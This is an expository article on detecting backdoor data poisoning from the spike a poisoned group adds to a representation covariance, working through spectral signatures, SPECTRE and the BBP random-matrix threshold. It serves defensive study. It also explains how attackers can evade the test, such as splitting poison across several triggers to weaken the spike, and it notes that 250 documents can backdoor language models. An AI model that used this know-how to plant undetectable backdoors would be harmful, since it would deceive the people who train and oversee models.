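# When a poisoned group in a dataset becomes visible in its covariance: the rank-one spike and its detection threshold

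## Poisoned data, representations and the covariance test

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds altered examples to a machine-learning model's training set, which can change what the model learns. One family of defences searches for these examples statistically. If the poisoned examples differ from the clean ones in a consistent way, they stretch the dataset in one direction, and this stretch appears in the covariance matrix, which summarises how the data spread out. Random noise also stretches any finite dataset, however, and can hide the poison when it is rare or lies close to the clean data. Random-matrix theory, which studies large matrices with random entries, gives the point at which this happens, called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) threshold.

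### How a backdoor enters a dataset

The most relevant poisoning attack here is the backdoor. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines backdoor poisoning as poisoning that makes a model misclassify inputs containing a particular pattern, the trigger, and traces the first such attack to 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they carried a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on signs without a sticker fell by less than 1%. Backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally on ordinary test images and only the attacker knows the trigger.

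The running example is a simpler case from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018). It uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. Tran, Li and Mądry took photographs of airplanes, turned one pixel near the bottom right of each one grey, gave them the label "bird" and added them to the training set. With 500 such images, the trained network classified about nine in ten marked airplanes as birds, and the attack did not change its accuracy on unmarked images.

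The "bird" class now holds two groups: 5,000 birds and 500 airplanes with a grey pixel. The poison fraction ε is the share of poisoned points in the whole set under analysis, here 500 out of 5,500, or 1/11. (Tran and colleagues call this setting 10% because they count the added images relative to the clean ones.) Across all ten classes, the same 500 images make up only 1% of the data. Examining one label at a time helps because the attacker has to put all the poison under the target label, which concentrates it there.

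Defenders do not always have such a partition. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents could backdoor language models of every size they trained. For the largest, with 13 billion parameters, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments such models read). If the number of poisons an attacker needs stays roughly constant as datasets grow, the poisoned fraction ε shrinks, and a defender needs to know how small it can get before a statistical test can no longer detect the poison.

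### Why the test looks at representations

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels. The grey pixel changes three of them. Airplanes also differ from birds in other ways, but photographs of birds vary so much that this variation hides the difference between the groups. Tran and colleagues tried their test directly on the images and found the signal too weak.

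They had more success using values computed inside the network. A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The outputs are the layer's activations. A *representation* is the vector of d numbers that a chosen layer produces for one example. Early layers tend to respond to edges and similar details, and later layers to features more directly related to the label.

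Training pushes the network to separate the two groups in these later layers. In the poisoned training set the trigger is an excellent predictor of the label "bird", so a network that amplifies it fits the data better. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, explain that the network gives clean and poisoned examples the same label based on different features. It classifies a clean example by the features of the target class, and a poisoned one by the features of its original class together with the trigger. When they plotted the activations of the last hidden layer, poisoned classes fell into two visible clumps, while a class of film reviews that the attacker had not targeted did not.

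No theorem guarantees that a network will place the groups far apart, so the distance between them has to be measured. To obtain the representations, the defender first trains a network on the suspect data, backdoor included. This kind of test can therefore work only if the attack has at least partly succeeded.

### Mean, covariance and the top eigenvalue

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers per example, and four examples give the vectors (12, 7), (8, 3), (11, 4) and (9, 6). Their mean is (10, 5). Subtracting it from each vector leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

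The variance of the first coordinate is the average of its squared values, (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5. The second coordinate has the same variance. The covariance between the two is the average of their products, (4 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5; it is positive because the coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix collects these numbers, with variances on the diagonal and covariances off it:

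Σ = [ 2.5  1.5 ; 1.5  2.5 ]

where the semicolon separates the rows.

This matrix gives the variance of the data in any direction, including directions between the axes. The variance along a vector u of length 1 is uᵀΣu. Along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, the four centred points sit at 2√2, −2√2, 0 and 0, so the variance is 4. Along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, the variance is 1. The variance in every other direction is between 1 and 4.

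These extreme values are the *eigenvalues* of the matrix, and the directions that attain them are its *eigenvectors*. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. For example, Σ times (1, 1) is (4, 4), four times the original. In d dimensions there are d eigenvalues. The largest always equals the greatest variance of the data in any direction, and the top eigenvector points along that direction. Neither coordinate alone has a variance above 2.5, so checking the coordinates one by one would miss the variance of 4. The same check could miss a backdoor, since there is no reason to expect it to line up with a single coordinate of a representation.

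A shifted group raises the variance because variance averages squared distances, so a few distant points add a lot to it. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses this to explain how to estimate a mean from corrupted data. If 1% of the points move the dataset's mean by 0.1 in some direction, they must lie about 10 units away on average, and they add about 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the variance in that direction. If the clean data have variance 1, the variance doubles, although the mean moves by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The covariance is also useful to a defender without trusted data, who has no clean mean from which to measure a shift but can compare the variance in one direction with the variance in the others.

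### The spectral test

The test takes the representations of one class, or of whatever set is under suspicion, and proceeds in three steps.

1. Centre the vectors: compute their mean x̄ and subtract it from each vector xᵢ.
2. Compute the sample covariance matrix, the average of (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ over all n points. This is a table of d × d numbers.
3. Find the largest eigenvalue and compare it with the largest value that clean data would plausibly produce. An excess is evidence of a second group.

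Tran and colleagues applied this idea from robust statistics to backdoors. They called the trace that a backdoor leaves in the covariance a "spectral signature", after the spectrum, a matrix's set of eigenvalues. Their procedure relies more on the top eigenvector than on its eigenvalue. It projects each centred representation onto that vector, squares the result to get an outlier score, removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. In practice, one computes the vector with a singular value decomposition of the centred data, a standard factorisation that gives the same direction without forming the covariance matrix.

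The method remains in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on code. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) computes the covariance of a class's representations in the same way, then flags samples whose projection onto the top direction is far above the mean.

Tran and colleagues also tried two simpler checks, the lengths of the representation vectors and their projections onto a random direction, but the clean and poisoned groups overlapped too much for either to be useful. Length is a poor guide in high dimension because a large shift in one direction barely changes it. For example, if clean vectors have 1,000 coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, their typical length is √1000 ≈ 31.6, and it varies from one vector to the next by about 0.7. Shifting a vector by 5 units in a fixed direction raises its typical length to √1025 ≈ 32.0, an increase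 smaller than the ordinary variation. Along that direction, however, the vector has moved by five standard deviations, so the poison is easy to detect if the direction is known. The top eigenvector is an attempt to find that direction from the data alone.

### The two-group model

To turn this into a prediction one needs a model of the data. The working model has clean points with mean μ and the same variance σ² in every direction, and poisoned points that are identical except for a shift by a fixed vector Δ:

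xᵢ = μ + bᵢΔ + σzᵢ

Here bᵢ is 1 if point i is poisoned and 0 otherwise, and each point is poisoned with probability ε. The noise vector zᵢ has d independent entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| n | sample size | number of points in the analysed set |
| k | poison count | number of poisoned points, k = εn |
| ε | poison fraction | share of all n points that are poisoned |
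| d | dimension | how many numbers make up each representation |
| γ | aspect ratio | d/n |
| Δ | mean shift | vector from the clean mean to the poisoned mean; its length ‖Δ‖ is the separation |
| σ² | noise variance | variance of the clean data in each direction |

With Gaussian noise, this is a standard mixture of two groups. Verzelen and Arias-Castro (2014), in *Detection and Feature Selection in Sparse Mixture Models*, frame detecting a second group as a test of Δ = 0 (one group) against Δ ≠ 0 (two groups). The model is also a restricted version of Huber's much older contamination model from robust statistics, in which a share ε of the data may come from any distribution.

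These assumptions simplify real data considerably. Representations of real bird photographs vary more in some directions than in others, so a large eigenvalue may reflect only an ordinary difference, such as that between ostriches and sparrows. Poisoned points may also be more or less spread out than clean ones, and an attacker doesn't have to shift them all the same way. Diakonikolas and Kane note that outliers at a typical distance from the mean, scattered in random directions, may be impossible to tell from clean data. A common shift is still a sensible starting point for backdoors, because all the poisoned examples share a trigger that the network has learned to respond to.

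### Detection and identification

*Detection* (deciding whether the set contains a poisoned group) is easy to confuse with the harder task of *identification* (deciding which points belong to that group).

Verzelen and Arias-Castro illustrate the gap between detecting two groups and sorting points into them. Suppose the groups are equally large and Δ and σ are known exactly. Even the best rule for sorting single points errs with probability P(Z > ‖Δ‖/2σ), where Z is standard normal. When the groups are two standard deviations apart, it misclassifies about 16% of points. Collecting more data would not lower this error rate, because the rule already uses the exact Δ and σ. More data does improve detection, which pools weak evidence from many points.

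A rare group can also be detectable when almost none of its members can be identified. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, simulated a million numbers with variance 1, of which 1,000 had a mean of 2.04 and the rest a mean of zero. About 500 of the shifted numbers exceed 2.04, but so do nearly 21,000 of the others by chance, so there is no hope of picking out the 500. Yet the total count above 2.04 is about 480 higher than it would be without the shifted group, and chance alone moves that count by only about 140, so the group's presence is fairly clear. This example has a single dimension, so the direction of the shift is known in advance, which makes detection far easier than it is for a defender with a thousand-dimensional representation.

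The procedure of Tran and colleagues tries to identify poisoned examples without first detecting whether a class contains any. It takes an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples and removes one and a half times that many from every class. With a bound of 250 and ten classes, it discards 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. Their supporting theorem shows that the top eigenvector separates nearly all poisoned points from nearly all clean ones if ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, a demanding condition that means a separation of about eight standard deviations when ε = 1/11. They did not try to optimise the constant, so smaller separations may be enough. However, this version of the theorem also assumes access to the true covariance matrix, which is unknown in practice.

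A defender must estimate the covariance from n vectors of d numbers each. When d is not small compared with n, the estimate is so noisy that even clean data produce a largest eigenvalue well above σ², with a meaningless eigenvector. For which values of ε, Δ, d and n can the test distinguish the poison from this noise?

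## Calculating the variance that a poisoned group adds

In an infinitely large sample, which has no sampling noise, a poisoned group would add a fixed amount of variance. This is the signal that any test has to detect against the noise in a finite sample. If the clean and poisoned points have the same spread, the amount depends only on the poison fraction ε and the mean shift Δ.

### From two means to one formula

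Let Σ_clean and Σ_poison be the covariance matrices of the two groups, each measured around its own group's mean. The clean mean is μ and the poisoned mean is μ + Δ, so the mean of the whole set is

m = (1−ε)μ + ε(μ + Δ) = μ + εΔ.

The poisoned group shifts the overall mean, m, by a distance ε‖Δ‖ towards its own mean. Relative to m, the clean group is centred at −εΔ and the poisoned group at (1−ε)Δ.

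The covariance of the whole set is the average of (x − m)(x − m)ᵀ over all points. For a clean point, x − m = (x − μ) − εΔ, and multiplying this by its own transpose gives four terms. Two of them contain x − μ exactly once. They average to zero, because clean points deviate from their own mean by zero on average. The remaining terms give the group averages:

- clean points: Σ_clean + ε²ΔΔᵀ
- poisoned points: Σ_poison + (1−ε)²ΔΔᵀ

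Weighting the groups by their shares, 1−ε and ε, gives ΔΔᵀ a total coefficient of (1−ε)ε² + ε(1−ε)². This factorises as ε(1−ε)[ε + (1−ε)], which is just ε(1−ε). Therefore

Σ = (1−ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms are the average spread within the groups, and the last is the spread between their means. Tran and colleagues derive the same formula in the proof of their theorem. (Anyone following their appendix should know that one line has the poisoned group's mean where the overall mean belongs.)

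In a one-dimensional dataset with nine clean points at 0 and one poisoned point at 10, the mean is 1. Each clean point adds 1² = 1 to the sum of squared deviations, and the poisoned point adds 9² = 81, which is nine-tenths of the total of 90. The variance is 90/10 = 9. This equals 0.1 × 0.9 × 10², the product of the poisoned fraction, the clean fraction and the squared distance between the two groups.

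### Why the factor is ε(1−ε)

In the two-group model, bᵢ is 1 for a poisoned point and 0 for a clean one. Each point is poisoned with probability ε, so bᵢ has variance ε(1−ε). Multiplying bᵢ by Δ, the difference between the group means, scales this variance to ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² along the direction of Δ.

A factor of ε² would be correct for the squared movement of the overall mean, (ε‖Δ‖)², which is far less than the added variance when ε is small (about 1% of it when ε = 0.01).

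A group with share ε adds ε‖Δ‖² to the variance if we measure distances from the clean mean instead of the overall mean. *Mean-Shift PCA by Knockoff Mean* (Li, Li and Yao, 2026) does this by setting the clean mean to zero and not re-centring the contaminated data. Re-centring subtracts the squared movement of the mean, ε²‖Δ‖², and leaves ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖². The re-centred value is 1% smaller when ε = 0.01 and 9% smaller when ε = 1/11. A defender who doesn't know the clean mean has to use the re-centred version.

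The factor is largest at ε = 1/2 and is the same for ε and 1−ε, so the covariance doesn't show which group is poisoned. If 90% of a class were poisoned, the clean 10% would produce the same spike as a poisoned 10% in an otherwise clean class.

### One extra direction

ΔΔᵀ is a table of d × d numbers, but every column is a multiple of the same vector Δ. Mathematicians call such a matrix *rank one*. Multiplying it by a vector u gives Δ(Δᵀu), which is zero whenever u is perpendicular to Δ. Along a unit vector at angle θ to Δ, the poison adds a variance of

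ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² cos²θ.

It adds the full amount along Δ, a quarter of it at 60 degrees and nothing at 90.

If both groups have variance σ² in every direction, the top eigenvalue is σ² + ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖², its eigenvector points along Δ, and the other d−1 eigenvalues stay at σ². Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, obtain these eigenvalues for a related problem, in which an algorithm collects images from a shifted distribution and some ordinary images slip in by mistake. Dividing by σ² gives the spike in noise units:

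s = ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖²/σ².

The top eigenvalue is then (1 + s) times the clean variance. With d = 1,000 and s = 2, it triples, while the total variance rises by only 0.2%. Even a tiny spike stands out in this idealised matrix, but noise can hide it in a finite sample.

### The same split in a finite dataset

The formula also holds exactly for any finite dataset, without assuming Gaussian noise or random sampling, when ε is k/n and the means and covariances are those of the actual groups. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) gives the same split into within-group and between-group parts for any number of groups, using sums of squares instead of averages. For two groups, the between-group sum of squares is k(n−k)/n times the squared distance between the group averages.

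The distance between the two sample averages includes sampling error. If n clean points are split at random into two groups, the averages will differ, and the between-group term along the line joining them will be dσ²/n on average, whatever the sizes of the groups. For 5,500 points with 4,096 coordinates, this is about 0.74σ². A nonzero distance is therefore not evidence of poisoning by itself.

Granziol and Flynn use the split to argue that targeted poisoning should not create new outlying eigenvalues in the covariance of a model's raw inputs. They assume the poison is rare and the trigger is small compared with the distances between class means, which makes ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² small. This agrees with the failure of the spectral test on raw CIFAR-10 images. The argument doesn't rule out a large spike in a later layer, where training may have greatly increased ‖Δ‖.

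### Groups with different spreads

Poisoned points may be more tightly clustered than clean ones, for instance if the network responds to the trigger and ignores most of the rest of the image. Suppose that, in every direction, the clean points have variance σ² and the poisoned points have variance τ². The ordinary eigenvalues become (1−ε)σ² + ετ², and the top one still exceeds them by ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖², whatever the value of τ². At ε = 1/11, even a poisoned group with no spread lowers the ordinary eigenvalues by only 9%.

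A poisoned group that is stretched in one direction can add a spike of its own, but a rare group has to be stretched a lot. At ε = 0.01, the group's variance in that direction would have to be 201σ² to raise the overall variance there by 2σ².

The spike can be harder to detect from the top eigenvalue when the clean data has unequal variance across directions. Suppose both groups have variance 10 along one axis and 1 along another, and the poison adds a spike of 4 along the second axis. The eigenvalues change from 10 and 1 to 10 and 5. The variance along Δ grows fivefold, but the top eigenvalue stays at 10 and its eigenvector is perpendicular to Δ. Gabetni and colleagues state that any shift in the mean strictly raises the largest eigenvalue, but this example shows that the claim does not hold for all covariances. Weyl's theorem, which they cite, guarantees only that adding the between-group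 term does not lower any eigenvalue.

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that the direction separating poisoned from clean CIFAR-10 representations was often one in which the clean data varied little, so projections onto the top eigenvectors mixed the two groups. To correct this, they project the data onto its leading singular directions and estimate the clean mean and covariance there with methods that tolerate outliers. They then rescale the data so that the clean variance is about equal in all of those directions.

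When the spike is large enough, the top eigenvector must point roughly along Δ whatever the shape of the two groups. *VLMGuard*, a method for detecting malicious prompts to models that take both images and text, comes with a bound of this kind. Write W for the within-group part of the covariance, (1−ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison, and ‖W‖ for its largest eigenvalue. The variance along the top eigenvector is at least the variance along Δ, which is at least the spike. It is also at most ‖W‖ plus the spike times cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the top eigenvector and Δ. Combining the two gives the result in *VLMGuard* (2024):

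cos²θ ≥ 1 − ‖W‖ / (ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖²).

If the spike is twice as large as ‖W‖, the angle θ between the top eigenvector and Δ is at most 45 degrees. Tran and colleagues use the same argument to show that cos²θ is at least 2/3 when ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε. These are worst-case guarantees, and the alignment may be much better. If the within-group variance is equal in all directions, the top eigenvector of this idealised covariance lies exactly along Δ, however small the spike.

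### Poison with several triggers

An attacker can also weaken the spike by spreading it over several directions. Hayase and colleagues tested an attack that divides the poisoned images into m groups and marks each group with a different pixel. At test time the attacker applies all m pixels at once, which strengthens the trigger.

Suppose m poisoned groups each hold a share ε/m of the points, and their shifts are mutually perpendicular with length ‖Δ‖. Measured from the clean mean, each group adds variance ε‖Δ‖²/m along its own shift. Re-centring on the mean of the whole dataset removes a little variance along the average of the shifts. The added covariance therefore has m−1 eigenvalues of ε‖Δ‖²/m and one of ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖²/m.

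| Number of triggers | Added variance per direction, for ε = 1/11 and ‖Δ‖ = 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.26 |
| 2 | 4.55, 4.13 |
| 4 | 2.27 (three times), 2.07 |

The total hardly changes, but the largest spike falls to roughly 1/m of its former size.

Perpendicular shifts are the best case for the attacker. If every poisoned image shows a truck labelled "deer", the groups' shifts may all include the difference between trucks and deer in the network's representation. When each pair of shifts has cosine c, the spike along their average is (1 + (m−1)c)/m times the single-trigger spike. For two triggers with shifts 60 degrees apart, the spike is three-quarters as large as with one trigger, so the second trigger shrinks it much less than in the table.

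Li and colleagues prove a related result for large samples. They assume the shift directions are random, which makes them almost perpendicular in high dimension. Each group with a strong enough spike then has its own outlying eigenvalue, whose size doesn't depend on the other groups. Their theorem requires all groups to have the same covariance. They leave open the sample eigenvalues of mixtures whose groups differ in both mean and covariance, although the formula for Σ covers that case.

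### Which ε a paper means

The formula needs ε as a share of all the points under analysis. Papers often report a different number under the same symbol. For 500 poisons added to 5,000 clean images of the target class:

| Quantity | Value | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons ÷ all points in the class | 500/5,500 = 9.1% | the covariance formula; the theorem of Tran and colleagues |
| Poisons ÷ clean points in the class | 500/5,000 = 10% | the experiments of Tran and colleagues and of Hayase and colleagues |
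| Number of poisons | 500 | the algorithm of Tran and colleagues |

If r is the ratio of poisoned to clean points, then ε = r/(1+r) and the spike is r‖Δ‖²/(1+r)². When r is 10%, ε is 1/11, and using 10% for ε instead overstates the spike by 9% if ‖Δ‖ is known. If ‖Δ‖ must be inferred from the shift in the overall mean, the same error understates the spike by 10%.

Using the poisoned group's share of the whole training set, about 1% here, to analyze the "bird" class alone would cause a much larger error, understating the spike more than eightfold.

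### A check on published numbers

Tran and colleagues published enough numbers to test these formulas on two real backdoors, airplanes labelled "bird" and cars labelled "cat". They report how far the poison moved the mean representation of the class, and the three largest singular values before and after adding the poison. The comparison below combines their numbers with the formula and does not appear in their paper.

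The overall mean moves by ε‖Δ‖, so dividing the reported movement by ε gives ‖Δ‖. The airplane dataset has 500 poisons added to 5,000 clean images, so ε = 1/11, ‖Δ‖ is 6.194 × 11 ≈ 68.1, and the spike is (1/11)(10/11)(68.1)² ≈ 384. The squared top singular value of the centred data matrix equals n times the top eigenvalue of the covariance. That eigenvalue is at least as large as the spike, so the top singular value is at least √(5,500 × 384) ≈ 1,453.

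| | Airplanes as birds | Cars as cats |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the overall mean (reported) | 6.194 | 7.343 |
| Separation ‖Δ‖, assuming 500 poisons | 68.1 | 80.8 |
| Spike | 384 | 539 |
| Minimum top singular value, 500 poisons | 1,453 | 1,722 |
| Top singular value with poison (reported) | 1,613 | 1,884 |
| Top singular value, clean images only (reported) | 1,194 | 1,017 |
| Minimum top singular value, 250 poisons | 2,007 | 2,379 |

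Both reported values lie above the minimum for 500 poisons. The published table doesn't give the poison count, but it can't be 250, the other count that Tran and colleagues used. With only 250 poisons, the same movement of the mean requires a larger separation, which raises the minimum well above the reported values. Assuming 5,000 clean images, the figures require at least 398 poisoned airplanes and 412 poisoned cars. The paper's text also suggests 500, since it reports that 10% poison reliably installed these two backdoors and 5% did not.

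The caption describes the singular values as those of the covariance matrix, while the main text refers to the centred data matrix. If the caption is right, the top eigenvalues of the covariance are 1,613 for the birds and 1,884 for the cats. But unless the poisoned images vary more than the clean ones, the top eigenvalue can't exceed the clean images' top eigenvalue plus the spike, which would be 1,578 for the birds and 1,556 for the cats. If the main text is right, the top eigenvalues are 473 and 645, below the limits of 669 and 746. The main text is therefore almost certainly right. This comparison helps to interpret the published figures, but it can't test the variance formula, which is an algebraic identity.

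The figures also give an upper bound on how much the images vary along Δ within their groups. For the birds and airplanes, the total variance in that direction is at most 473 and the spike accounts for 384 of it, which leaves at most 90 for variation within the groups. The clean birds' variance along their own top direction is 285. For the cats and cars, the corresponding figures are 106 and 207. In both cases, the poison shifted the class in a direction in which its members otherwise varied relatively little. Hayase and colleagues later observed the same pattern in their own experiments.

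Poisoning adds one large singular value at the top and moves the old ones down a place with little change, which is the effect of a rank-one addition. The clean birds' two largest values are 1,194 and 1,116; after poisoning, the second and third largest are 1,207 and 1,130. For the cats, 1,017 and 892 become 1,031 and 914. Li and colleagues prove that in large samples, when the shift has a random direction, the clean data's main directions remain after contamination, but their ranks may change.

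## Finding the level below which noise hides the spike

Random noise has the same variance in every direction, but a finite sample of it varies more in some directions than in others. A poisoned group shows up only if its spike raises the top eigenvalue above the level that noise reaches by itself.

### How noise spreads out the eigenvalues

If n clean points have d independent coordinates, each with variance 1, their true covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so all its eigenvalues equal 1. In the sample covariance matrix, each off-diagonal entry differs from zero by about 1/√n. For n = 5,500 that is only 0.013, but with d = 1,000 there are almost a million such entries, and their effects on the eigenvalues add up.

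The average squared eigenvalue equals the sum of the squared matrix entries divided by d. Each row contributes about 1 to that sum from its diagonal entry and about d/n from the rest, so the average is 1 + γ, where γ = d/n. The average eigenvalue stays at 1 because it equals the average variance of the coordinates. The sample eigenvalues therefore have a standard deviation of √γ, here 0.43, although the true ones are identical.

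Marchenko and Pastur worked out the full distribution in 1967. As d and n grow with a fixed ratio, the eigenvalues of pure noise with variance σ² fill the range from

σ²(1−√γ)² to σ²(1+√γ)².

The upper end, called the noise edge, is 2.03 times the clean variance in the example. It would be 1.73 times with ten points per dimension and 4 times with one. If d is larger than n, the formula for the edge still holds, but the surplus eigenvalues are exactly zero because n points cannot spread out in more than n directions.

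Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, plot the sample covariance eigenvalues for 1,000 noise vectors with 500 coordinates. The theoretical range runs from 0.09 to 2.91, and they warn that someone who saw only these eigenvalues might conclude that the data had a low-dimensional structure. They also note that the Marchenko–Pastur law describes proportions of eigenvalues, so on its own it would allow a few to fall beyond the edge. A separate theorem shows that the top eigenvalue of pure noise converges to the edge, and without this result a single eigenvalue above the edge would not be evidence of structure in the data.

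### The transition at s = √γ

Now let the true covariance have one larger eigenvalue, σ²(1+s), while all the others stay at σ². Statisticians call this a spiked model, after a proposal by Iain Johnstone. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved that as d and n grow with ratio γ, the top sample eigenvalue tends to

- σ²(1+s)(1+γ/s) if s > √γ
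- σ²(1+√γ)², the noise edge, if s ≤ √γ.

The two expressions agree at s = √γ. Below that value, the top eigenvalue has the same limit as it would with no spike.

A spike can be visible even when its true eigenvalue lies inside the noise range. In the setting of Bandeira and colleagues, with γ = 0.5, the threshold is √0.5 ≈ 0.71. A spike of s = 1.5 gives a true top eigenvalue of 2.5, which is inside the noise range. Noise along the spike's direction combines with noise in the other directions to raise the predicted sample eigenvalue to 2.5 × (1 + 0.5/1.5) ≈ 3.33, well outside that range. When Bandeira and colleagues simulated this case, one eigenvalue separated from the rest. With s = 0.5, none did, and the histogram looked like that of pure noise.

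Just above the threshold, the top eigenvalue moves away from the edge very slowly. Subtracting the second limit from the first gives an excess of

σ²(s−√γ)²/s.

The square makes this tiny when s is close to √γ. For γ = 0.5, a spike 10% above the threshold raises the top eigenvalue only 0.2% above the edge. A practical test needs some margin for random fluctuation at the edge, so it will miss some spikes above the theoretical threshold. *Spectrum Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on differentially private learning, gives an example with d/n = 0.191, where the threshold is 0.44 in noise units but a test with a finite margin flagged the spike only at about 0.96. An estimate based on where the curves crossed recovered the theoretical threshold to within a few percent, which suggests that the discrepancy came from the margin rather than an error in the theory.

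The threshold is named after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché, who discovered the transition for data with complex Gaussian entries, where exact formulas are available. Their paper, *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005), which Baik and Silverstein built on, covers samples with at least as many points as dimensions and also gives the distribution of the top eigenvalue around its limit. Baik and colleagues conjectured that real-valued data would have the same critical value.

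Baik and Silverstein confirmed this and extended the limits to any aspect ratio and to non-Gaussian data. Their result requires each data vector to be a fixed matrix times a vector of independent, identically distributed entries with a finite fourth moment. Debashis Paul independently obtained the limits for real Gaussian data with d < n, and showed that an eigenvalue outside the noise range has Gaussian fluctuations around its limit.

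All these results assume that d and n are of comparable size. If n grows much faster than d, γ tends to zero and the threshold vanishes. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (Sakuma and Valeau, 2026) notes that every fixed spike is then visible and the top sample eigenvalue tends to the true top eigenvalue.

### Deriving the threshold

Baik and colleagues wrote that the critical value came out of the details of their computation and that they did not yet have an intuitive reason for it. A later argument by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2012), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations of large rectangular random matrices*, makes its origin easier to see. It starts from a data matrix that is the sum of a simple signal and noise:

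Y = θuvᵀ + N.

Y has d rows and n columns, one column per data point. The signal has strength θ. Its direction in the representation space is the unit vector u, which has d entries. The unit vector v has n entries, which give the relative amount of the signal that each data point receives. The entries of N are independent Gaussians with variance 1/n, which corresponds to σ² = 1. With this scaling, YYᵀ is the sample covariance, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of Y.

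Suppose Y has a singular value z whose square, λ, lies above the noise edge. We calculate the values of θ for which this can happen.

1. Let a and w be the unit singular vectors that belong to z. By definition Yw = za and Yᵀa = zw. Inserting the formula for Y gives

 Nw + θ(vᵀw)u = za

 Nᵀa + θ(uᵀa)v = zw.

2. Use the second equation to eliminate w from Nw in the first. The result is

 (λI − NNᵀ)a = zθ(vᵀw)u + θ(uᵀa)Nv.

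 Since λ exceeds every noise eigenvalue, the matrix on the left has an inverse. Multiply both sides by that inverse and then by uᵀ. The term containing Nv becomes negligible in large matrices, because the noise gives Nv no tendency to line up with u. What remains is

 uᵀa = zθ(vᵀw) · uᵀ(λI − NNᵀ)⁻¹u.

3. The eigenvectors of pure noise point in random directions, so u has a squared component of about 1/d along each of them. The last factor is therefore close to A, the average of 1/(λ−λⱼ) over the d noise eigenvalues λⱼ. Hence uᵀa = zθA(vᵀw). Exchanging the roles of rows and columns gives vᵀw = zθB(uᵀa), where B is the same kind of average over the n eigenvalues of NᵀN.

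4. Multiply these two equations together and cancel the common factors. This leaves the equation of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi for an outlying singular value:

 λAB = 1/θ².

5. NᵀN has the same nonzero eigenvalues as NNᵀ and differs only in its number of zeros, so B = γA + (1−γ)/λ. The Marchenko–Pastur law determines A through the quadratic equation γλA² − (λ+γ−1)A + 1 = 0. Together they simplify the product λAB to λA − 1, which is the average of λⱼ/(λ−λⱼ). The condition becomes

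 average of λⱼ/(λ−λⱼ) = 1/θ².

6. When λ is very large, the left side is close to zero. It grows as λ comes down towards the noise edge, but at the edge it reaches only 1/√γ. A solution above the edge therefore exists only if 1/θ² < 1/√γ, which means θ² > √γ. Solving for λ gives (1+θ²)(1+γ/θ²), the limit in the theorem with s = θ².

For γ = 0.5 and s = 1.5, the solution is λ = 10/3, with A = 0.5 and B = 0.4. These values give λAB = 2/3 = 1/s, as required.

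A threshold exists because the average in step 6 stays finite at the edge. The terms with λⱼ close to λ become huge there, but there are too few of them to make the average infinite. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's companion paper, *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations of large random matrices* (2011), traces this to the noise density, which falls to zero like a square root at the edge. If the density stopped abruptly at a positive value instead, the average would be infinite there, and even the weakest spike would produce a separate eigenvalue.

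### Applying the threshold to a poisoned dataset

The poisoned dataset of the two-group model has a spiked covariance, but its points do not follow the distribution that Baik and Silverstein assumed. In a Gaussian spiked model, the projections of the points onto the spike's direction form a single bell curve with variance σ²(1+s). In a poisoned dataset, they form two bell curves of variance σ² with centers ‖Δ‖ apart, a large one for the clean points and a small one for the poisoned points. In general, no fixed matrix turns a vector of independent, identically distributed entries into such a mixture, so a spiked covariance alone does not justify using the theorem.

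The signal-plus-noise form closes this gap. In the two-group model, point i is xᵢ = μ + bᵢΔ + σzᵢ, where bᵢ is 1 for poison and 0 otherwise. If k of the n points are poisoned and ε = k/n, subtracting the sample mean gives

xᵢ − x̄ = (bᵢ − ε)Δ + σ(zᵢ − z̄).

The first part is a number times the fixed vector Δ. Placing the points side by side as columns therefore gives a rank-one matrix, Δ times the row of centred labels, plus noise. This is exact and does not require the labels to be even approximately Gaussian.

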